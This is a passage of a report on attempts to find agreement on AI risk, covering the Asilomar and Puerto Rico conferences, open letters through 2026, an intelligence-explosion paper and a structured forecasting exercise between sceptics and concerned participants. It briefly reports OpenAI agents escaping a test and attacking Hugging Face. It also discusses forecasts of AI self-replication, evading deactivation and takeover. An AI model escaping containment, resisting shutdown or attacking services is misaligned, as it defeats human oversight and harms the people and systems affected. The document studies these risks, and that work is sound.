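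*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about any large-scale loss of control and about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The group that examined these fears suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". Other groups discussed privacy, criminal uses of AI, and legal liability.

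All the panel's members were leading AI researchers. They reviewed earlier writings on the subject, but the futurists whose forecasts they rejected were not on the panel. So the report is decent evidence of what prominent AI researchers thought in 2009, but nobody present had the job of defending the opposite view. The phrase "overall skepticism" also does not show how many members dissented, if any did.

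Horvitz and Selman had chosen Asilomar partly for its symbolism, because biologists had met there in 1975, but they saw limits to the comparison. The biologists were in the middle of a moratorium and had to act quickly, while AI researchers openly called their own progress disappointing.

### Puerto Rico 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, invited people with alarming forecasts to a conference in San Juan on 2–5 January 2015. FLI and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, paid for it, with support from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no media and applied the Chatham House Rule to encourage candour. By contrast, 16 journalists had attended the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA.

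Horvitz, Selman and all three founders of DeepMind sat on the organising committee. At least five members of the 2009 panel attended. Selman, Tallinn, Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI was on the discussion panel. Other sessions dealt with the economy, the path to human-level AI, and law. No session covered discrimination or surveillance, so the conference had little to attract the researchers who later formed the field of AI ethics.

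In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for that session, Selman told the guests that opinion had shifted among "a good fraction" of AI researchers since 2009, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. But he saw no consensus on what to do about it, and he said AI researchers could not copy the biologists. The DNA experiments had posed an immediate danger, which physical containment greatly reduced. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but restricting the underlying techniques would be much harder because self-driving cars need them too. He thought an agreement to build safeguards into AI systems was more promising.

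The conference led to a list of research priorities and an open letter in favour of "robust and beneficial" AI. Leaders from universities and industry signed the letter, according to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015). *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question* (Brustein, 2023) describes the tone of these documents as predominantly upbeat. A research agenda suited this group well because people who expected an intelligence explosion and people who considered it fiction could both support more research on reliable systems.

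### Asilomar 2017 and the 90% rule

Two years later FLI held a conference at Asilomar to find out whether AI researchers had a shared vision. It describes the procedure in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). The organisers read existing reports on AI, compiled a long list of opinions and reduced it to a set of draft principles. They surveyed the guests before the meeting and revised the draft heavily. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles, added several and wrote competing versions of others. A final survey measured support for every version, and the organisers kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported, which left 23 principles.

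This process was more careful than most. Participants could change the text, and a group of just over a tenth could block a principle. But the rule could only protect opinions that participants held, and the guests were leaders from universities, companies and several institutes that study existential risk. The 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) cover privacy, human rights, weapons and shared prosperity, but none mentions discrimination. FLI's account of the procedure doesn't list the rejected versions, which would have been the best guide to where the participants disagreed.

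In principle 19, the participants agreed that they had no consensus on how capable AI could become, and advised against assuming a firm limit. Two scientists who count as supporters of the principle interpreted it differently. Dan Weld of the University of Washington, who signed the list, agreed with the principle as a scientist, but it bothered him that it seemed to imply superhuman AI was an imminent danger. He worried much more about job losses and terrorists. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the principle as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that.

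Others thought the principles too weak. Hibbard, who had been in Puerto Rico, wrote in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017) that the two principles on transparency were "much too narrow" because they covered only accidents and court decisions. The list was still a public success. By the time California's legislature endorsed it in a resolution, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others had signed it. The legislature could endorse it easily because no principle set a deadline or required a particular company to act.

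### Letters without a meeting

Open letters reach potential signatories as finished texts, so people who disagree with a sentence can only refuse to sign or write their own letter.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yann LeCun refused to sign because he rejected the premise. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied more fully. The letter had cited "Stochastic Parrots", their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but objected that it drew attention to hypothetical powerful minds and away from what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and taking people's data. They wanted rules that would make the companies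 transparent and accountable.

Two groups of researchers who both wanted to restrict the same companies published competing texts within days of each other. At a conference, they could at least have argued over a draft.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, declared in its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and several Chinese researchers. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later helped measure the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, signed too. The sentence contains no probability, date or policy, so a company head could sign it and carry on as before, as critics complained at the time.

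The superintelligence statement of October 2025, again from FLI, is also one sentence long but much more demanding. The table compares it with the other letters.

| Text | Signatories | Request | How to tell whether it has been met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | 31,810 people | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Clear: a named model and a minimum period |
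| Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI scientists, executives and public figures | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | No test |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | 106,385 people | Ban superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support | A ban is easy to recognise, but neither condition for lifting it has a measure |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,324 employees of leading AI companies | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | Tools could exist, but the letter sets no pace |

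Unusually, the superintelligence statement calls for a ban that would last until scientists reached agreement, but it sets no threshold for agreement like the 90% rule. The AI Impacts survey found researchers far apart, so people who want a permanent ban can sign the statement believing that scientists will never agree, and others can sign it expecting agreement within ten years.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

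The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" came from inside the AI companies. It had 1,134 signatures at its launch on 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by the time Willison wrote about it on his weblog. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Fortune (2026) reports that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

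In an earlier letter, from 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked their companies to stop suppressing criticism, and six of them withheld their names, The Hill reported. The 2026 letter made its request to the US government instead, and an Anthropic employee could sign it alongside her chief executive.

The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the ability to slow down, which Fortune made clear by describing tools for use "if it ever becomes necessary". CNN's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), presented the request as a call for an actual slowdown.

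The letter's wording invites such different readings. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) find three claims in the letter, namely that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to "pace" it is a good response. They note that the letter doesn't specifically justify any of these claims, and they call "pacing" vague. In their own version, governments would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research, and companies that crossed one would have incentives to move resources into safety or into spreading existing AI. They add that AI could still improve much faster under this policy than it does today. Someone who wanted this policy and someone who wanted to slow AI down could therefore both have signed the letter.

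Companies have a reason to ask the government for help. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that no laboratory thinks it can slow down alone, though Geoffrey Irving thinks the companies exaggerate this. A public list of names can help by showing each company that people at the others would accept a joint limit. It doesn't show what share of employees agree, because it leaves out those who declined to sign. The companies were also not united on everything. A few days earlier, Anthropic had not signed an open letter defending openness in AI and had then published its own position.

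### The 22-author paper on an intelligence explosion

In September 2026 two of the letter's signatories, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, joined Hinton, Bengio, Horvitz and 17 others in a much longer paper on the same subject, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They think AI research has not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but is probably approaching it.

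Chan and colleagues' argument depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI systems amount to a larger research workforce, which improves the systems further, but each improvement is also harder to find than the last. They describe the balance with a number, r, for a future in which AI does all the research. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

In their model, r = λ/β, where λ measures how strongly extra research labour speeds up progress and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^(λ − β). They average earlier estimates for three areas of AI research, which gives 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress would be more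 than ten times as fast as today.

The paper already contains most of the objections a sceptic could raise. For two of the three areas, the 90% interval for r extends well below 1. The estimates also come from years in which companies were rapidly adding computing power, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. If the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody yet knows whether it does. This question is a crux, meaning that its answer would change a participant's view on the larger dispute, and companies have data that could help answer it.

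The paper's most quotable number, and one of its weakest, comes from "tentative extrapolations" that Chan and colleagues mention, in which AI can by mid-2028 complete research projects that take people months. These assume that the length of task AI can complete keeps doubling about every three months, as it has since 2024 on METR's measure. Fist and colleagues cite the same METR publication for a doubling time of roughly seven months. If AI could complete tasks of one working day in September 2026, that length would grow by mid-2028 to 128 working days at the faster rate and 8 at the slower one.

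On policy, the 22 authors agree that governments should get more information about automated research inside companies, develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare society for one. They list measures for governments to "consider", such as placing independent auditors inside companies or limiting how far capabilities may increase within a given period. They want governments to weigh these measures against the drawbacks of delay and the risk that officials could slow every company except one they favour. The proposals are more specific than principle 22 of the Asilomar list, which required "strict safety and control measures" for self-improving AI without naming any. But the authors leave open whether and when to slow down.

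The 22 authors include employees of competing companies, academics and policy researchers, but their opinions are less varied. At least nine had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and neither LeCun nor Narayanan and Kapoor took part. The paper is therefore a good statement of what concerned researchers can agree on and where they are unsure, but it is not an agreement between them and their opponents.

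### Do short texts leave the dispute out?

Viktoriya Krakovna helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference. A few months later, in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015), she passed on a comparison by the blogger Scott Alexander, who had collected the opinions of prominent researchers. According to Alexander, both the sceptics and the "believers" thought that a few bright people should start work on the problem, but that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. They differed in which point they stressed.

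Krakovna found this encouraging. But the two camps still disagreed about how likely the danger was, and they could agree on the policy only because it required so little of them. The agreement did not last. Eight years later FLI called for a pause, and in 2025 for a ban.

Short texts often win support by leaving out the dispute, not because they are short. The superintelligence statement is only one sentence long but contains a demand many researchers would refuse, while the 23 Asilomar principles require very little. Broad agreement comes more easily when a text doesn't specify who has to give something up and when. Signature counts can't confirm this, because some of the texts were open to anyone and others only to employees.

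CAIS had a good reason to leave things out of the extinction statement, however. It published the statement because experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and because it wanted everyone to know how many others shared that concern. A worried researcher may keep quiet because she expects her colleagues to laugh. Once Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading companies have signed, she can point to them. If the text had included a probability or a policy, some of them would not have signed, and she would have lost that protection.

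The later careers of the 2009 panel's members fit this account. Five of the 25, including both chairs, signed the extinction statement, and Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith co-wrote the 2026 paper. The five had not necessarily changed their minds, since a person can consider extinction unlikely and still want governments to work on preventing it. If they had, it isn't clear that conferences and letters were the cause. Selman had credited better machine perception, and the extinction statement appeared two months after GPT-4. The texts probably did more to let people state their opinions than to change them.

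A few sentences from respected scientists can also make a concern harder to voice. In 2009, an AI researcher who worried about losing control of AI could read in the panel's report that the leaders of her field were generally unworried.

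## Structured forecasting exercises between concerned and sceptical participants

Participants in a forecasting exercise, unlike signatories of an open letter, have to state how likely they think a catastrophe is and explain why. The organisers can then check whether discussion changed anyone's estimate. The most thorough such exercise on AI risk took place in spring 2023. Two groups whose initial estimates differed by a factor of 250 spent eight weeks trying to work out why they disagreed.

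### A method from psychology

The 2023 exercise was an adversarial collaboration. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes this as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. Psychologists with rival theories normally run separate experiments and then criticise each other's methods in print. In an adversarial collaboration, they write down what each theory predicts, agree on a method and commit to publishing the result, whichever side it favours. Many collaborations also appoint a neutral arbiter to settle arguments about the design.

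In an early case from 1988, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had contradictory results on whether people perform better when they help to set their own goals. They designed new experiments together, with a colleague as mediator, and traced much of the contradiction to the instructions they had given their comparison groups. Erez had curtly told her group what to do, while Latham had given his group reasons.

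Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist and Nobel laureate in economics, later championed adversarial collaboration, but it is still rare. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) searched for completed or nearly completed projects and found 17, plus one whose authors had given up on a joint paper.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. FRI gave participants incentives to share persuasive arguments.

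The two groups' estimates of AI risk stayed far apart. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a lesser catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about every other extinction risk, but the difference was largest for AI.

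Critics thought the tournament had not given participants a fair chance to persuade each other. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and doubted that a few months of discussion, spread over a dozen other questions, could make up for that. One participant recalled that comments and messages dwindled as the tournament went on. Another did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

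### Eight weeks of discussion

FRI designed the follow-up with these complaints in mind. From the tournament it recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% and given good reasons. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected each to give a risk above 10%. It found them through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project, and then through a wider search.

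All 22 participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which either the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

The project ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. Participants argued on an online forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarise the other's view before looking for cruxes. The sceptics read a series of essays arguing that AI could make this century decisive, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned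 group.

By the end, the median sceptic had moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. That closed about a fifth of the gap in percentage points, but the discussion accounts for little of that change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited growing political and public attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover", which is a different bad outcome. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, and the sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46% even though their median rose.

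### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap. One was that the participants had not engaged enough or did not understand each other. At the end of the project, the researchers asked each participant for the three best arguments on each side and compared the answers.

Each side summarised the other's views well. Concerned participants knew that sceptics thought it very hard to kill everyone, that extinction would require many things to go wrong, and that the case for expecting it was mostly theoretical. Sceptics knew that concerned participants pointed to rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and commercial pressure on companies to be careless. Sceptics could also explain instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire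 resources and avoid being switched off.

However, the sceptics' list left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, as a reader noted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's Effective Altruism Forum summary. That argument was that survival would require many things to go right. Both groups were therefore making the same kind of argument from opposite starting points, and the sceptics, at least in their summaries, had missed this.

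FRI also did not ask participants during the project whether the other side understood them. It judged the summaries itself, which is weaker evidence than an opponent confirming that a summary is fair. Some participants complained of misunderstandings, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics. Still, a simple failure to listen can't explain a gap this large.

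### How to measure a crux

The next explanation for the disagreement was that the groups expected different things in the near future. If so, they should be able to name events before 2030 that would bring their views closer. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned the best into 33 questions that each took participants about ten minutes, and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the risk of catastrophe if it happened.

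Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about the risk from the answer. This value is low if the event would greatly change their estimate of the risk but almost certainly won't happen, or if it is likely but wouldn't change the estimate.

Take a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Her two possible future estimates have to average out to her present one:

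0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

If her possible later estimates averaged 22%, she would already expect to be less worried later, and should lower her estimate now. Her average expected change of view is therefore always zero, so the value of information has to measure the size of the possible changes in either direction.

Rosenberg and colleagues measure it on a logarithmic scale, because they consider a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Their published values match this formula, where C is the event and U is the catastrophe:

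VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D(p, q) = p log₁₀(p/q) + (1 − p) log₁₀((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the distance between a new estimate p and the old estimate q. In the example, D is 0.0536 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives a value of information of about 0.0127.

That number means little by itself, so Rosenberg and colleagues compare it with the most a question could be worth. For someone who gives the catastrophe a 25% chance, learning for certain whether it would happen would be worth 0.244. The example question is worth about 5% of that, which is close to the result for the median concerned participant's best question. The median sceptic's best question was worth nearly 10% of the maximum, but someone who starts at 0.1% has much less uncertainty to remove.

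The table shows some of the questions. All figures are group medians, with the concerned group first. Without any of these events, the starting medians were 25% and 0.10%.

| Event by 2030 | Probability of event | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Share of maximum value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar evaluator concludes that AI can replicate on its own, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 1.35% / 0.90% |
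| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 2.43% / 0% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 0.43% / 1.15% |
| Two of the US, China, EU and Russia declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 2.04% / 0% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% | 0% / 0% |

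Each group would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because participants would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence. The other camp's experts did not have the same effect. For example, the median sceptic would not react at all if leading alignment researchers became much less worried. One sceptic explained that these researchers' reasons had not convinced him so far, so he didn't see why he should follow them if they changed their minds.

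Economic growth, which people often discuss as a sign of dangerous AI, was useless as a crux at the 4% level. Growth of the world economy above 15% in some year before 2070 mattered a great deal to the concerned group, whose median probability for it was 43%, compared with 2% among sceptics. But of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight a lower one, and four saw no difference. Some took the growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

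### Why the best shared crux closed so little of the gap

The answer to a question can inform two people without bringing their views closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore calculated a second measure, the value of discrimination, which is how much closer two people can expect their views to be once they know the answer. It is negative if they can expect the answer to push them further apart.

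They calculated it for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The best question overall was whether METR would find dangerous autonomous abilities. The middle pair for this question were "Blake", a sceptic, and "Yael", who was concerned (both aliases).

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Probability that METR finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
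| Risk if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The gap widens if METR finds the abilities, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly moves, and it narrows if METR doesn't find them. To weigh the two cases, Rosenberg and colleagues took the geometric mean of the pair's odds, which gives a probability of about 22% that METR finds the abilities. With this weighting, they report that the expected gap falls from 22.7 to 21.48 points.

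However, an ordinary weighted average of 30.3 and 19.2 gives about 21.7. The published figure is slightly lower because Rosenberg and colleagues also measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. They calculate how much each person's forecasting score would improve by adopting the other's view, if the other is right. For probabilities a and b, the two improvements add up to (a − b) times the difference between the logarithms of the odds. For Blake and Yael, the total is 0.493 now, 0.696 if METR finds the abilities and 0.401 if it doesn't. The weighted average of the last two is 0.466, about 5% lower than now. Taking the exact published percentage (5.35%) off 22.7 points gives 21.48.

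The reduction is small because Yael's two possible future estimates, weighted by Yael's own probabilities, must average 22.9%, as in the earlier example. By those probabilities, the expected gap does not shrink at all. It shrinks in the calculation only because the compromise gives the worrying result a lower probability than Yael does. The small reduction therefore has little to do with stubbornness. A shared crux can bring two people much closer only if they disagree strongly about whether the event will happen.

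In another pair, "Flint", a sceptic, put the chance of METR's finding at 1%, while "Riley", who was concerned, put it at 55%. Answering the same question would remove 23% of their disagreement.

The sceptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising her estimate to 1%, because the average of her possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about one event at a time, so they don't know how people would react if several surprising things happened together, which is probably how a sceptic would come to change her mind.

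All these figures depend on how well people can predict their own reactions, and some evidence suggests they do so poorly. Concerned participants often said that new policies would hardly change their estimates, but three of them then lowered their forecasts because of political attention to AI. One question asked how participants would estimate the risk after two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. The concerned participants' median answer was 37% when they had ten minutes, but 17% in the version that took an hour, which was below their starting estimate. The sample was also so small that many of the questions' rankings could be due to chance.

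### Agreement over a thousand years

Rosenberg and colleagues found more support for a third explanation, that the groups disagreed about the long term. Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450 and three sceptics answered "never".

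In follow-up interviews and written comments, sceptics explained why they expected humans to stay in control for four more centuries despite such powerful AI. A long tail of important tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag far behind software, and an AI without physical abilities would have difficulty taking over physical resources. Society might also decide not to use the most powerful systems, or find them too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

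The groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median probability that at least one of them would happen was 40% in the concerned group and 30% in the sceptical group, but the groups expected these harms at very different times.

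| When the first of these harms happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100%. The two groups agree on 30% to 40% largely because that range comes from adding up forecasts that disagree in every period. The agreement does show that the sceptics were not people who thought AI would turn out fine. But a government deciding what to do in the next ten years would still get different advice from the two groups.

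The two groups also remained far apart on extinction. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. The gap was much smaller for people deliberately using AI to cause extinction (0.5% and 0.03%). Most of the dispute is therefore about whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals of their own. The gap was also large when the question allowed for survivors. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%.

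### Different ideas of good evidence

The last explanation was that the groups differed in how they think about the future in general. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would die out within decades. The concerned group thought it extraordinary to expect people to survive alongside something more intelligent, given what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

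Sceptics relied more on base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and distrusted arguments with many steps. Concerned participants thought AI too unusual for base rates to help much. Rosenberg and colleagues call this a difference in worldview, but they observed it only in a debate about AI. They would need to know whether the concerned participants also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects, as a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected. If not, those participants may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, whatever their general preferences. A similar exercise on another subject could help decide between these explanations.

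### The forecasts in late 2026

The question about autonomous abilities stays open until 31 December 2030. For the answer to be yes, METR or a similar organisation has to conclude that AI can copy itself, support itself and survive attempts to shut it down. The attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026 is the kind of real-world demonstration that sceptics had asked for. But it does not settle the question by itself, because breaking out of a test does not prove that a system can do all three.

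The last condition is also ambiguous. One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, asked what it means to avoid deactivation "in the wild". An AI might only have to rent servers from several companies and start new copies whenever one is shut down, or it might have to break into secure private data centres, which would be far harder. The two groups could agree on what an AI had done and still disagree on whether it met the condition.

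Even a clear "yes" might not persuade everyone. One sceptic argued in 2023 that a system could just barely have all three abilities, that the question did not require it to harm anyone, and that such a finding would lead people to improve their safeguards.

The tournament's near-term forecasts have done badly. The median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that occurred.

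These mistakes weaken the sceptics' case where it rests on slow progress. Several of them had argued that 2100 was too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction. But the two groups disagreed mostly about what powerful AI would do, and the sceptics had said in advance that many milestones would not worry them. They gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, compared with the concerned group's 10%, but said this would raise their estimate of the risk only to 0.12%. Their position is consistent, but it means they could be wrong about capabilities for years without having to change their view of the danger.

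### Does argument fail to change minds?

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that thoughtful people "converged very little" after engaging with each other at length, which raises questions about how far rational debate can shift opinions on AI risk. The result is real, but it supports only a narrow conclusion about the limits of debate.

FRI chose people who were unlikely to change their forecasts. The sceptics had already spent months in a tournament designed for persuasion and still put the risk below 1%. Anyone the tournament had persuaded to go higher would not have qualified. The concerned participants were mostly people who knew the subject well, and FRI had picked them partly for their ability to present their side. Arguments that both sides had already considered should not change their views much. A fairer test would recruit people who had not yet made up their minds, or at least include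 a comparison group that made forecasts without discussion. Without such a group, researchers cannot separate the effect of the debate from that of news during the same eight weeks.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum drew a stronger conclusion, arguing that if a long, complicated argument doesn't persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough. His point would be stronger if those records covered similar questions. Superforecasters earned theirs mainly by predicting geopolitical events up to two years ahead, and in one large project the average question was open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology accurately over a 77-year period.

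The exercise also included very few sceptical scientists. Only two of the 11 sceptics were domain experts, and the tournament from which FRI recruited them had counted graduate students in synthetic biology and think-tank researchers as experts, along with AI researchers. All 11 concerned participants were domain experts. The study therefore can't show whether the groups disagreed because one group knew more about AI, because people who already worry about AI choose to study its risks, or because forecasters are trained to trust base rates. It also can't show what would happen if AI scientists who disagree, such as Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, spent 80 hours together.

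Recruiting through a funder's contacts also narrowed the concerned side, because Open Philanthropy's staff recommended people whose arguments they knew and respected. Researchers who worry more about discrimination or concentrated power might have raised different cruxes. They would also have had trouble expressing their concerns in a forecast about extinction, since FRI's definition of existential catastrophe excludes a world where an AI or a dictator permanently controls billions of people. One reader on LessWrong thought extremely bad outcomes were about five times as likely as extinction. Such a person could look much less concerned in this study than in the AI Impacts survey, which also asks about severe disempowerment.

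Single probabilities may exaggerate the disagreement. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance, not randomness. It gives the example of a die that is known to have a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. If forecasters gave ranges like this, a sceptic who estimated 0.1% but couldn't rule out 5% might overlap with a concerned participant who estimated 20% but couldn't rule out 2%. Several participants described their estimates as very rough, but the medians don't show this.

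The study has since appeared in the peer-reviewed journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Its subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, whereas the original report referred to its "potential and pitfalls". Peer review is a useful check on the analysis, but it can't make up for a sample of 22 people.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields have changed participants' views somewhat more, by their own account. Isch and colleagues heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 projects, mostly in psychology and related fields. About 34% said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. One scholar said people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Most thought the work was better than their usual research, and 27 of the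 29 would do it again.

These figures are probably too favourable. Isch and colleagues wrote to 87 people, but nobody who had abandoned a project replied. Philip Tetlock, one of the survey's three authors, has long promoted the method and also co-wrote the AI study. Even in this sample, no scholar said the results had favoured the opponent's theory over their own, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their views enough.

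The psychologists also had the advantage of being able to run an experiment and look at the results together, while FRI's participants could only agree on what to look for and wait until 2030. But an experiment isn't always a useful test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that if researchers look for an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction, they may end up testing something peripheral to all of them. FRI's best shared crux may have had a similar weakness, since it interested both groups but neither thought the answer would settle much.

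The sceptics may have disagreed with the concerned participants less about policy than about probabilities. Many considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity.

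## Public debates, joint articles and shared experiments

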